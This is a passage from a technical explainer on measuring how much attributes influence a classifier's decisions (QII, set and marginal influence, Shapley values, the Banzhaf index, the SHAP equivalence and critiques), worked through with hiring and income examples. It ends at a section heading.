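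In the longer version of *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to the distribution of scores. A few top departments have very high scores, up to 18.36, which pull the average up to 2.72, while most others cluster near the bottom. The software measures contributions relative to the average, so from about 61st place downwards all four areas appear to lower a department's score, even though 61st is in the top third. When the outcome is rank, this happens only from about 131st place.

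Pliatsika and colleagues suggest that Texas A&M should focus on systems research if it wants to improve its rank. The figures do not quite support this advice, because they compare the department's present output with that of other departments and do not measure how many places it would gain from an additional paper in each area.

Pairwise comparisons are easier to interpret. Georgia Tech ranks fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford has higher publication figures in every area except systems. Georgia Tech's lead in systems, 7.8 to 5.4, is worth about five places and outweighs its lower figures elsewhere.

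Pliatsika and colleagues also returned to the moving company, with simulated applicants described by sex, race and lifting ability. In the historical data, women had lower lifting ability and qualification scores than men, and Black applicants had lower qualification scores than white applicants despite similar lifting ability. The researchers trained two ranking programs on these data and explained the positions of 100 applicants from a test set of 2,000. One program appeared not to use sex, but race improved many applicants' positions by roughly 400 places. The other used all three attributes, and sex and race often mattered more than lifting ability. After the researchers adjusted the data to reduce the bias, sex and race still dominated the second program's rankings. An auditor would therefore have to examine each program separately, even when both were trained on the same data.

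To check the explanations, Pliatsika and colleagues added up the contributions for each candidate and compared the total with the actual result. Their method averaged 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, averaged between 0.94 and 1.00, depending on the dataset. However, exact Shapley values add up to the right total by construction, so this test checks the arithmetic but not whether each attribute received the right share.

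Another test checked whether departments with similar publications and similar ranks received similar explanations. Methods that measured influence on rank did best, which is unsurprising because the test used rank to decide which departments were similar. When Pliatsika and colleagues repeated the test with scores in place of ranks, methods that measured influence on the score did better.

They also tried the explanations on 13 people from their own university, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, professors and research staff. Seven received explanations of rank and six explanations of score, and each person answered 22 questions about CS Rankings. The rank group answered 73% correctly and the score group 67%. The rank group was also slightly more confident, at 4.15 against 3.90 on a five-point scale. The difference in accuracy is little more than one question per person,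 and with such small groups one or two participants could account for it. Pliatsika and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Members of the score group said they could not tell why a tiny difference in score should put one department several places above another.

All these measurements keep the scoring formula fixed and change a candidate's attributes. Someone designing a ranking may instead want to know how much the weights matter. Standke and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, replace the weights with random ones and keep the candidates' records fixed. They can then count the pairs of candidates that change order, the changes among the top *k*, or the places that one candidate gains or loses. A college could count the reordered pairs to see whether its choice of weights affects the ranking as a whole, and the places gained or lost to see whether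 that choice affects a particular applicant.

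## Measuring several attributes together

Replacing one attribute at a time can miss attributes that a classifier uses. Rule 2 hires only men who can lift, so it rejects each of the 40 women who cannot. Replacing only such a woman's gender can turn her record into that of a man who cannot lift, and replacing only her lifting ability can turn it into that of a woman who can. The rule would reject either record, so each attribute has zero influence on the decision about her, although the rule uses both. Replacing the two attributes together gives her the gender and lifting ability of a random applicant. Since 30 of the 100 applicants are men who can lift, she then has a 30% chance of being hired, and their joint influence is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30.

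Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that accepts only people who are old and have a high income. Changing just the age or just the income of a young person with a low income doesn't change the decision, but they call it misleading to conclude that neither attribute has any influence. The same problem arises when either of two attributes is enough. If a firm hires anyone with a degree or ten years' experience, an applicant with both will be hired whichever one the analyst replaces.

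Datta and colleagues measured how often single attributes fail to change a decision, using 19,537 people from the adult dataset, the census records behind their income classifier. For each person, they looked for the input with the most influence on that person's classification. For more than half of them, no single input had any influence. Datta and colleagues conclude that decisions are more likely to change when several inputs change together. The experiment did not test this directly, but it must be true when all the inputs are replaced. That turns a person's record into somebody else's, and the classifier puts some people in each income class, so anyone's classification could change. The result does not show how many inputs an analyst would have to replace to change a person's classification. Two might be enough for some people, while others might need five or six.

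### Set influence

The definition of influence extends directly from one attribute to a set of attributes *S*:

influence of *S* = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

X₋ₛUₛ is X with its values for the attributes in *S* replaced by those of U, the second random record. If *S* contains only one attribute, this is the same as the earlier definition.

All the new values come from the same record U, so they keep their correlation with one another but lose their correlation with the rest of X. In the income data, for example, marital status and relationship are separate inputs. If an analyst replaces both, the new values come from one real person, so "husband" still appears with "married". The pair may no longer fit the age or occupation in the record being changed.

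With a dataset, the analyst shuffles the columns in *S* as a block, putting each in the same new order. Shuffling them separately would also break the correlation within the set, and the woman who cannot lift would have a 20% chance of a job instead of 30%. One shuffle of a block takes as many classifier calls as one shuffle of a single column.

Adding an attribute to a set can reduce the set's influence. Suppose a lender's classifier flags an application if the stated income differs from the income on the applicant's tax record, which happens in 2% of cases. Replacing the stated income alone creates a mismatch for nearly everyone, so the decision changes with an average probability of about 0.98. Replacing both incomes together copies a pair that usually matches, so the average falls to 0.04. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues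 (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure, in models that add up a separate contribution from each attribute. In simulated data, two closely correlated attributes that pushed the prediction in opposite directions had less importance as a pair than either had alone.

The analyst needs to choose the quantity of interest carefully when the set is large. If the analyst replaces every input, the altered records are random records from the same population, so the overall outcome rate cannot change. Under rule 2, it is 30% before and after. The set of all inputs therefore has zero influence on the overall rate, even though those inputs fully determine the decisions. The average probability that a decision changes avoids this problem. Under rule 2, it is 0.42 for both attributes together, compared with 0.26 for lifting ability and 0.20 for gender.

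### Marginal influence

The influence of a set does not show what each of its members adds. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to measures of this kind, makes the same point about indices that treat a group as a unit: they give its total contribution without distributing credit inside it. Datta and colleagues therefore define the marginal influence of an attribute *i* over a set *S* that does not contain it. This is the extra influence from replacing *i* when the attributes in *S* are already replaced:

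marginal influence of *i* over *S* = Q(X with *S* replaced) − Q(X with *S* and *i* replaced)

An attribute's marginal influence equals the influence of a set that includes the attribute minus the influence of the same set without it. Both set influences begin with the same term, Q(X), which cancels in the subtraction.

The table gives the hiring rates under rule 2 that are needed to work out the marginal influences.

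| Attributes replaced | Women's rate | Influence on women's rate | Men's rate | Influence on men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 60% | |
| Gender | 10% | −0.10 | 30% | +0.30 |
| Lifting ability | 0% | 0 | 40% | +0.20 |
| Both | 30% | −0.30 | 30% | +0.30 |

For women, lifting ability has no influence alone, but its marginal influence after gender is −0.30 − (−0.10) = −0.20. This is because the rule uses lifting ability only in records marked "man", and replacing gender creates such records. Gender's marginal influence after lifting ability is −0.30 − 0 = −0.30, three times its influence alone.

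For men, by contrast, lifting ability has an influence of +0.20 when it is replaced alone and none when it is replaced after gender. Replacing gender leaves half of the men with the entry "man", and 60% of those can lift, so the rule hires 30% of the men. Men who can lift also make up 30% of all applicants, so replacing lifting ability as well makes no difference.

An analyst therefore cannot calculate a set's influence by adding up the influences of its members. Those influences sum to −0.10 for women and +0.50 for men, but the set's true influence is −0.30 for women and +0.30 for men. If the analyst replaces the attributes one after another, their marginal influences do add up to the set's influence, but each attribute's share depends on the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each attribute's share over all the orders.

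Marginal influence also helps an auditor who has measured a set of attributes avoid wrongly concluding that the classifier uses all of them. Under rule 1, which hires everyone who can lift, replacing gender and lifting ability together raises women's hiring rate from 20% to 40%, an influence of −0.20. Lifting ability alone also has an influence of −0.20, so gender's marginal influence is zero. In general, adding an attribute that the classifier ignores doesn't change a set's influence.

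The sign of marginal influence also differs between publications. When Sliwinski and colleagues, including Zick, describe the method, they subtract the expected outcome before the extra replacement from the expected outcome after it. Lifting ability's marginal influence on women's hiring would then be +0.20.

### Which sets to measure

Columns that encode a single attribute belong in one set. Many programs accept only numbers, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns an attribute such as marital status into several columns, one for each category, containing 1 if the person belongs to that category and 0 if not. Replacing one of these columns alone can produce a person who is both married and divorced, or who has no marital status.

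Measuring columns separately can cause serious errors even in the hiring example. Suppose the file stores lifting ability in two columns, "can lift" and "cannot lift", and rule 1 hires a person only if the first contains 1 and the second contains 0. Replacing either column alone can make a woman who can lift fail the rule, but it cannot make a woman who cannot lift pass. The hiring rate for women falls from 20% to 8%, so each column has an influence of +0.12. Replacing both columns together gives the correct figure, −0.20. The single-column results have the wrong sign, and adding them up would make the error worse.

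Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, compared two ways of computing a Shapley value for an attribute that spans several columns, either by adding up the columns' values or by treating the columns as one set. They trained a random forest on four categorical attributes from the census income data (marital status, type of employer, race and education) and scored each attribute both ways for 5,000 people. The ranking of the attributes differed in 10% of cases. For one married local government worker, education looked important when they added up the columns but not when they treated them as a set. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns a common misconception.

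Duplicate columns are easy to overlook when they have different names. The income classifier of Datta and colleagues received both Education and Education-Num, which is the same level of schooling written as a number. One man in their examples has the values "11th" and 7, and another has "Preschool" and 1. Replacing either input alone narrowed the income gap between the sexes by 0.02. These two results do not show how much schooling contributes to the gap, because the other column still gave the classifier the person's real level.

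Closely correlated attributes can cause the same difficulty even when they measure different things. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* describes a random forest that classifies breast tumours with about 97% accuracy from a set of measurements. Shuffling any one measurement hardly reduces the accuracy, because the others contain much the same information, so none of them appears important.

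Bosschieter and colleagues found the same thing in a model that predicts depressive symptoms in adolescents from 154 measurements. Twelve of these describe life events by whether they were chronic, controllable, and good or bad. The twelve are highly correlated, and each had fairly low importance, but the group they belonged to, life events and trauma, mattered most. This is partly because the training method divides a signal evenly among the attributes that share it.

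In another model, which predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement, Bosschieter and colleagues grouped attributes of each patient's neighbourhood, such as median income and the share of people living alone. The group was about eight times as important as race, and more important than age and sex combined. These comparisons depend on the grouping, since they set several attributes against one or two. An analyst who publishes such a ranking should also give the results for each attribute in the group.

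How much correlation lowers attributes' separate scores depends on the method. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) draws replacement values that fit the rest of the record. If a model uses both temperature and season, each leaves few plausible values for the other, so both get low scores. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the joint score for temperature, humidity and season was well above the sum of their separate scores during the day, especially in the evening rush hour. Temperature and season accounted for most of the difference. QII does not restrict replacement values in this way, so if a classifier used temperature alone, QII would measure temperature's full influence however closely it followed the season. In QII, correlated attributes need joint measurement when the classifier bases its decision on several of them.

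Marital status and relationship in the income classifier are good candidates for measuring together, because replacing them separately moved the gap between the sexes by equal amounts in opposite directions. Replacing only one creates contradictory records, such as an unmarried husband. Replacing both at once would show how the classifier's use of family circumstances affects the gap.

*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) lists subject knowledge, statistical clustering and the model's structure as three sources for groups of attributes. An auditor with only black-box access cannot use the model's structure. A scikit-learn example clusters measurements by rank correlation and keeps one from each cluster, which suits a developer who can retrain the model. Someone auditing an existing classifier can keep every input and treat each cluster as a set, although the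 result will depend on how strong a correlation she requires.

Correlations between attributes don't show which ones a classifier uses together. In the example of the old and the rich, the classifier would require people to be both even if age and income were unrelated in the population. The analyst therefore has to start from a suspicion, perhaps based on the firm's stated policy or a complaint. If she suspects that a classifier considers gender only for applicants who meet some other condition, she can first replace the attribute that condition depends on and then measure gender's marginal influence.

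### The number of sets

An analyst usually cannot test every set of attributes. Each attribute is either in a set or out of it, so *n* attributes form 2 to the power *n* sets, including the empty one. The arrest classifier's six inputs form 64 sets, and the income classifier's 13 form 8,192. Shuffling the 32,561 income records just once for each set would take about 267 million calls to the classifier. With 154 inputs, as in the model of depressive symptoms, the number of sets has 47 digits. Sliwinski and colleagues name heavy computation as one of the method's two main drawbacks.

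Treating two attributes as one halves the number of sets of attributes. Bosschieter and colleagues sorted their 154 measurements into nine groups, which have only 512 combinations. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) proposes searching sequentially for small combinations of groups that predict well. But any search that starts with the most influential single attribute and adds others can fail on a case like that of the woman who cannot lift, where both attributes have zero influence at the first step. Measuring every pair would catch her case, and 13 inputs have only 78 pairs. It would still miss a decision that changes only when three attributes change together.

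## Dividing a joint effect among attributes

The Shapley value divides a joint influence among attributes by averaging over every order in which an analyst could replace them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Datta and colleagues put attributes in place of the members and set influence in place of the earnings. For *n* attributes:

Shapley value of *i* = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of the marginal influence of *i* over the attributes that come before it

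Many orders put the same attributes before *i*, so the calculation needs only the influence of each set. The income classifier's 13 inputs have about 6.2 billion orders but only 8,192 sets. Choosing an order at random is equivalent to picking a number from 0 to n − 1, each equally likely, and then choosing that many of the other attributes at random to come before *i*.

Gender and lifting ability can be ordered in only two ways. The table shows the calculation for both orders, for two women whom rule 2 rejects. The quantity of interest is each woman's own chance of a job.

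| Applicant | Order of replacement | Gender | Lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who cannot lift | Gender first | 0 | −0.30 |
| | Lifting ability first | −0.30 | 0 |
| | **Shapley value** | **−0.15** | **−0.15** |
| Woman who can lift | Gender first | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| | Lifting ability first | −0.30 | 0 |
| | **Shapley value** | **−0.40** | **+0.10** |

The woman who cannot lift fails both of the rule's requirements, and each attribute gets half of the joint influence of −0.30.

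The +0.10 for the strength of the woman who can lift looks odd, because rule 2 rejects every woman regardless of strength. It comes entirely from the order in which gender is randomized first. Once her gender is random, she has a 50% chance of a job with her own lifting ability, but only a 30% chance if both values come from a random applicant. Her strength adds 20 percentage points in that order and nothing in the other, so the average is +0.10. Her strength had no effect on the actual decision, but it would have helped her if the rule had not already excluded her as a woman.

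The same calculation for the men gives the rest of the results under rule 2:

| | Gender | Lifting ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who can lift | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Women who cannot lift | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Men who can lift | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Men who cannot lift | +0.05 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Women's hiring rate | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Men's hiring rate | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
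| Group gap | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |

### The axioms

There are many ways to average marginal influences. Datta and colleagues justify their choice with axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet:

- Symmetry: if two attributes add the same influence to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
- Efficiency: the values of all the attributes add up to the influence of replacing every input together.
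- Monotonicity: if an attribute's marginal influence over every set is at least as high in one situation as in another, its value is at least as high too.

Efficiency determines the totals in the table. Replacing both attributes leaves anyone with a 30% chance of a job, so a rejected applicant's values add up to −0.30 and a hired applicant's to +0.70. There is more influence to divide when the decision is rarer. Datta and colleagues illustrate monotonicity with a hypothetical person who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently higher effect on one application, it should have a higher value in that application's report.

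In 1985, the economist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies these three axioms. Shapley's own theorem uses two other axioms in place of monotonicity. The dummy axiom gives zero to an attribute that adds nothing to any set. Additivity requires that an attribute's value for the sum of two quantities of interest equal the sum of its values for each.

Datta and colleagues prefer Young's version because they think additivity makes little sense for influence. It would imply, for example, that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every attribute's value by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. But the Shapley value is a sum of marginal influences with fixed weights, so it is additive whichever theorem one cites. The scaling they object to also follows from their basic definition of influence. If an analyst expresses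 a hiring rate as a percentage instead of a share, every influence correctly becomes a hundred times as large.

Additivity is useful too, because it makes gender's value for the women's hiring rate, −0.20, equal the average of its values for the 50 individual women. It also makes the value for the gap equal the men's value minus the women's, as long as no replacement puts the women ahead. Young's theorem doesn't change these numbers, but it lets someone who doubts additivity derive them from other assumptions.

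Efficiency can be harder to defend. Under rule 2, the two attributes have no joint influence on the overall hiring rate, so their Shapley values for that rate must add up to zero. Each is zero, even though the rule uses both attributes. Sliwinski and colleagues, including Zick, later wrote that no set of axioms is "universally correct" for influence measures. Their own monotonicity axiom is about data. If someone blames old age for a rejected loan, finding an older person whom the lender also rejected should strengthen that claim.

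### Equivalence with SHAP

The explanation method SHAP also computes Shapley values, but it starts from a random record and restores a person's real values, whereas QII starts from the real record and replaces them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) describes the version of SHAP that draws missing attributes from their marginal distribution, which gives exactly the same values as QII for one person.

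To see why, let w(S) be the expected output when a record keeps its own values for the attributes in *S* and takes all the others from a random record. This is the quantity SHAP divides. Let v(S) be the influence of *S* in QII, and *N* the set of all attributes. Replacing the attributes in *S* means keeping all the rest, so

v(S) = w(N) − w(N without S)

Game theorists call *v* the dual of *w*. The marginal influence of *i* over *S* is then

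v(S with i) − v(S) = w(T with i) − w(T)

where *T* contains every attribute that is neither *i* nor in *S*. If the attributes in *S* come before *i* in some order, those in *T* come after it, and reversing the order puts *T* first. Each marginal influence in QII therefore equals the marginal contribution in SHAP for the reversed order. Since every order has exactly one reverse, the averages over all orders are equal.

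For the woman who can lift, SHAP starts from a random record's 30% chance. Restoring her lifting ability while her gender is still random raises this to 50%, and restoring it after her gender has been restored makes no difference. The average of the two changes is again +0.10.

The proof holds only if the analyst draws all the replaced values from one random record, as Datta and colleagues do. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes QII as drawing each value separately. Separate draws would change the woman's figures to −0.35 for gender and +0.15 for lifting ability. Versions of SHAP that draw missing values conditional on the known ones also give different results. When all the replaced values come from one record, however, any objection to the marginal version of SHAP applies equally to Shapley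 values in QII.

### The Banzhaf and Deegan–Packel indices

Datta and colleagues discuss two alternatives to the Shapley value, both from the study of voting power. Suppose a firm hires anyone who has a driving licence and either experience or a reference, and an applicant has all three. To keep the arithmetic simple, the analyst switches attributes from "yes" to "no" instead of replacing them with random values. Switching the licence alone changes the decision, and so does switching experience and the reference together.

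| Index | Licence | Experience | Reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

To compute the Shapley value, the analyst goes through the six orders of switching the attributes and notes which switch changes the decision. The licence changes it in the four orders where the licence isn't last, so it gets 4/6. Experience changes it only in the order reference, experience, licence, and the reference only in the order experience, reference, licence, so each gets 1/6. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of set.

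The Banzhaf index instead gives every set equal weight, as if each of the other attributes had an even chance of being switched already. The licence matters in three of the four cases, all except when experience and the reference are both gone. Experience matters in only one, when the reference is gone and the licence is not. When there are many attributes, most sets contain about half of them, so the index depends mainly on sets of that size. Datta and colleagues recommend it where large sets are likely to have the most influence, and the Shapley value where small sets might matter too.

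The Banzhaf index satisfies symmetry and monotonicity but not efficiency, so its values need not add up to the total influence. However, if an analyst merges two attributes into one, the merged attribute's value is the sum of the two separate values, which suits attributes stored in several columns. For example, experience and the reference together get 1/2 whether the analyst treats them as one attribute or two. The Shapley value gives them a total of 1/3 as two attributes and 1/2 as one. This is why Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün got different rankings when they added up the columns of a categorical attribute.

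The Deegan–Packel index considers only minimal sets, which change the decision but would not if any member were left out. In this example, the minimal sets are the licence alone and experience together with the reference. The index gives each minimal set an equal share and divides that share equally among the set's members. It works only when each set's effect is all or nothing, so it cannot handle influences such as −0.30.

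Datta and colleagues link this index to a formal theory of responsibility. In that theory, a factor's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor could make a difference. In an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Datta and colleagues calculate that the index is also 1/6, but this cannot be right, because the index's values, unlike responsibilities, always add up to 1. Each of the 11 voters therefore gets 1/11.

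If only some combinations of changes are possible, an analyst can average over those alone. Datta and colleagues say that any choice of average is a normative decision about which marginal influences should count.

### Two personal reports

Datta and colleagues used Shapley values to explain decisions about individuals whose results might seem surprising. One example from the census data is a 23-year-old man they call Mr X, who has never married, left school in the 11th grade and works in craft and repair. He was born in Vietnam and reported capital gains of $14,344. The classifier put him in the low-income group, although only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 have low incomes. He might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason.

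His report lists the attributes from the most positive value to the most negative. Capital gains come first. Relationship, education and marital status come last, and marital status counted against him most. Race and country of origin fall in between. By efficiency, his values add up to minus the share of people whom the classifier puts in the high-income group. His capital gains raised his chances, but the other attributes together outweighed them, by about 0.24 if this share is close to the true 24%.

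The reports have separate bars for the classifier's two schooling columns, which makes it hard to tell how much schooling mattered overall. Mr Y, for example, is a fisherman with a preschool education. Datta and colleagues say that his low level of education was not very important to the classifier. But one schooling bar is near the positive end of the order, and the other is second from the negative end, after occupation. Replacing the two columns together would show how much his schooling mattered.

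Mr Z, from the arrest data, is a Black man born in 1984 who lives in the West and has no history of drug use or smoking. The classifier still predicted that he had been arrested. Race has the highest value in his report, followed by birth year and gender, while drug and smoking history come last. Datta and colleagues conclude that the classifier actively uses race. This follows from the dummy axiom, under which race would have a value of zero if replacing it never changed the expected outcome, whichever other attributes were also replaced. But the report does not show whether changing his race alone would have changed the decision, which the analyst would have to test separately.

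### Averages as explanations

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are "ill-suited as a general solution" to measuring the importance of attributes, and they name QII among the methods they criticise. One of their objections is that these methods run the classifier on records unlike any in its training data. The replacement step produces those records, so the objection applies to the influence of single attributes as much as to Shapley values.

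Another objection is that Shapley values are uninformative when a model does not simply add up the effects of its inputs. The example given is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the output, however large or small its own value. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each gets 6.67. Measuring the inputs one at a time does not separate them either, because replacing any one of them makes the expected output zero, so each has an influence of 20. The equal shares come from comparing each value with an average draw, not from averaging over orders. They are also a reasonable result of that comparison, because the expected output is zero unless all three values are kept.

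Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but Shapley values explain the difference between a person's outcome and an average that may not be a possible outcome for anyone. Under rule 2, for example, the average is a 30% hiring rate, but each applicant is either hired or rejected. People also prefer explanations that cite necessary causes. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow long, but only at certain temperatures. People would cite the temperature, since every long-winged beetle needs it, whereas Shapley values divide the credit among all the causes.

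This has the same structure as the licence rule. If a beetle has both mutations, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which agrees with people's preference. If it has only one, temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so the shares no longer reflect that preference. Switching one attribute at a time also fails to distinguish them, since removing either would have kept the wings short. The difference appears only across many beetles, so no measure based on this beetle alone could show it.

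The objection about action is more serious for anyone who receives a personal report. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and any change in *x* would lower it. Yet the Shapley value of *x* is +2, which might suggest that raising *x* would help. With only one attribute, the Shapley value equals the single-attribute influence, so the objection applies to both. A positive influence means that a person's value is better than a random one, but it doesn't show which change, if any, would improve the score.

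Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists relied on SHAP to judge whether a model was ready for use, even though they did not understand what its output represented.

### Credit for irrelevant attributes

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call an attribute relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of attributes whose values guarantee that decision. They show that Shapley values can be non-zero for irrelevant attributes and zero for relevant ones.

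Their example can be read as a hiring rule in which a firm hires experienced applicants if they have a degree and inexperienced ones if they pass a test. Every combination of the three attributes is equally common. The firm rejects an experienced applicant who passed the test but has no degree. Her experience and lack of a degree guarantee the rejection, so the test is irrelevant. Yet the test's Shapley value is +1/8, compared with −1/4 for experience and −3/8 for the degree. The firm hires another applicant who has experience and a degree and has passed the test. Experience is relevant to this decision, since experience and a degree together guarantee a job. But experience's Shapley value is 0, because it helps when the degree is fixed and the test result is random, and hurts by the same amount when the test result is fixed and the degree is random.

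The assumption that all combinations are equally common describes one possible population, so the objection does apply to Shapley values in QII. The woman who can lift is an even simpler case. Her gender alone guarantees rejection under rule 2, so her lifting ability is irrelevant, but it still gets +0.10. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant attributes can rank above relevant ones, for yes-or-no rules with any number of attributes.

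An irrelevant attribute always has zero influence when replaced alone. If changing it alone could change the decision, every set of attributes that guarantees the decision would have to include it, so it would be relevant. But many relevant attributes also have zero influence when replaced alone, as gender and lifting ability do for the woman who cannot lift.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) restates the objection with a more striking example. A decision tree sorts records into classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. For one record in class 1, the first attribute alone guarantees the class but scores 0, while an irrelevant attribute scores −0.5. This happens because the calculation averages the class numbers as if they were quantities. QII can avoid this by using the chance that the record keeps its original class as the quantity of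 interest. The first attribute then scores 0.5 and the others score 0.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose a similar change to SHAP, recording only whether the output matches the original one. They say this removes some of the known faults with almost no extra computation. The change cannot remove the test's 1/8 in the hiring example, because the decision there was already a yes or no.

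The critics have changed their account of the fault. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that they count some sets of attributes that should not count. The 2024 paper defends the Shapley value itself and locates the fault in the function that assigns each set its worth. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a function that depends only on whether the values in a set guarantee the decision. For the woman who can lift, this gives gender 1 and lifting ability 0. For the rejected applicant, experience and the degree get 1/2 each and the test gets 0. For the applicant with the driving licence, it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as before.

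This correction has drawbacks. It disregards how common each value is, so each attribute of the woman who cannot lift would get 1/2 whether 4 or 90 of the 100 applicants could lift. It also requires the analyst to establish that no possible input would change the decision, which a sample of queries to a black box cannot show. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a database theory paper that takes up the same criticism, notes that determining whether an attribute is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Any measure that always gave irrelevant attributes zero would face the same difficulty.

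The objection is right that a Shapley value is not a reason for a decision. A report to the woman who can lift would mislead her if it gave only her strength's contribution of +0.10. It should also include the fact that changing her gender alone would have got her the job. The +0.10 is still correct as an average comparison with random applicants, and unlike the corrected score, it depends on who those applicants are.

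### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if a method is complete and linear, no test based only on an attribute's score is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to a small change in that attribute. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute, an attribute's score depends only on its own function.

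The proof works by changing the model's behaviour far from the person's record, which can produce any score whatever the model does near that record. Suppose a loan applicant earns $50,000. One lender approves everyone who earns more than $45,000, and another approves everyone who earns less than $52,000. Each approves 60% of applicants. Both approve her, and her income has an influence of 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 on both decisions. But the first lender would reject her if her income fell to $44,000, and the second would reject her if it rose to $55,000.

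Shapley values in QII are linear and, by efficiency, complete, so the theorem covers them if the attributes have more than a few possible values, as income does, and the range of models is sufficiently flexible. The proof also uses models with continuous scores, but the example of the two lenders shows the same problem with yes-or-no decisions. The theorem does not cover single-attribute influence in general, because separate influences need not add up to the joint one. But the lenders use only one attribute, so the problem affects single-attribute influence too.

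Gender is different because it has only two values in the hiring data, so the only possible change is to switch it. Under a yes-or-no rule, replacing gender alone has a non-zero influence on a person's decision exactly when switching it would change that decision. A Shapley value does not show whether switching an attribute would change the decision, even when the attribute has only two values. The woman who cannot lift has a Shapley value of −0.15 for gender, but changing her gender alone would not get her the job.

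The theorem limits the conclusions a reader can draw from attribution scores. SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested for the problem by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to tell from the scores whether raising an attribute would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the attribute at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Methods that examine only small changes around a record did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results came from ordinary trained networks, not from models designed to defeat the method.

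Their solution is to run the model on the changed inputs. They consider a model with ten attributes whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, at least 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in an attribute moves the output by more than 1%. An analyst using QII already has the access this requires. To find out whether an extra $5,000 would help an applicant, she can add it to the record and run the classifier again.

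*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for separate attributes can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated attributes, and proposes scoring groups instead, as set influence does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated attributes can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can depend on such attributes to different degrees. This does not rule out an audit of one deployed classifier, which only needs a ranking that is faithful to that classifier. But if the firm retrains the classifier on similar data, the ranking may change even if its accuracy does not, and the auditor would have to measure it again.

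## Choosing the replacement values

An analyst who replaces an attribute's values has to decide where the new ones come from. In the examples so far, they have come from the whole population, but Datta and colleagues allow any source and say the choice depends on the question. To find which attributes matter most for a gap between groups, they draw values from the population, because there is no reason to prefer particular values. To explain why person A got a different decision from person B, they replace A's values with B's.

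The table shows results for the 100 applicants using five sources of replacement values. One column of results concerns the women's hiring rate under rule 1, which hires everyone who can lift. The other concerns rule 2, which hires only men who can lift, and its decision about a woman who can lift.

| Source of the new values | What the result compares the real values with | Lifting ability, women's hiring rate, rule 1 | Gender, woman who can lift, rule 2 |
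|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | A random applicant's | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| One fixed person, here a man who can lift | That person's | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| A comparison group, here the men | A typical group member's | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Uniform distribution | Every possible value, equally weighted | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Applicants with the same other attributes | Those of otherwise similar people | 0 | −0.75 |

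Rule 1 hires 20% of the women on their real records. After the replacement, the share it hires equals the share of new values that are "can lift", which is 40% when the values come from all applicants, 100% from the fixed person, 60% from the men, 50% from the uniform distribution and 20% from the women themselves. Every figure in the column is correct, so a report that gives an influence without naming the source of the replacement values is incomplete.

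### What each choice measures

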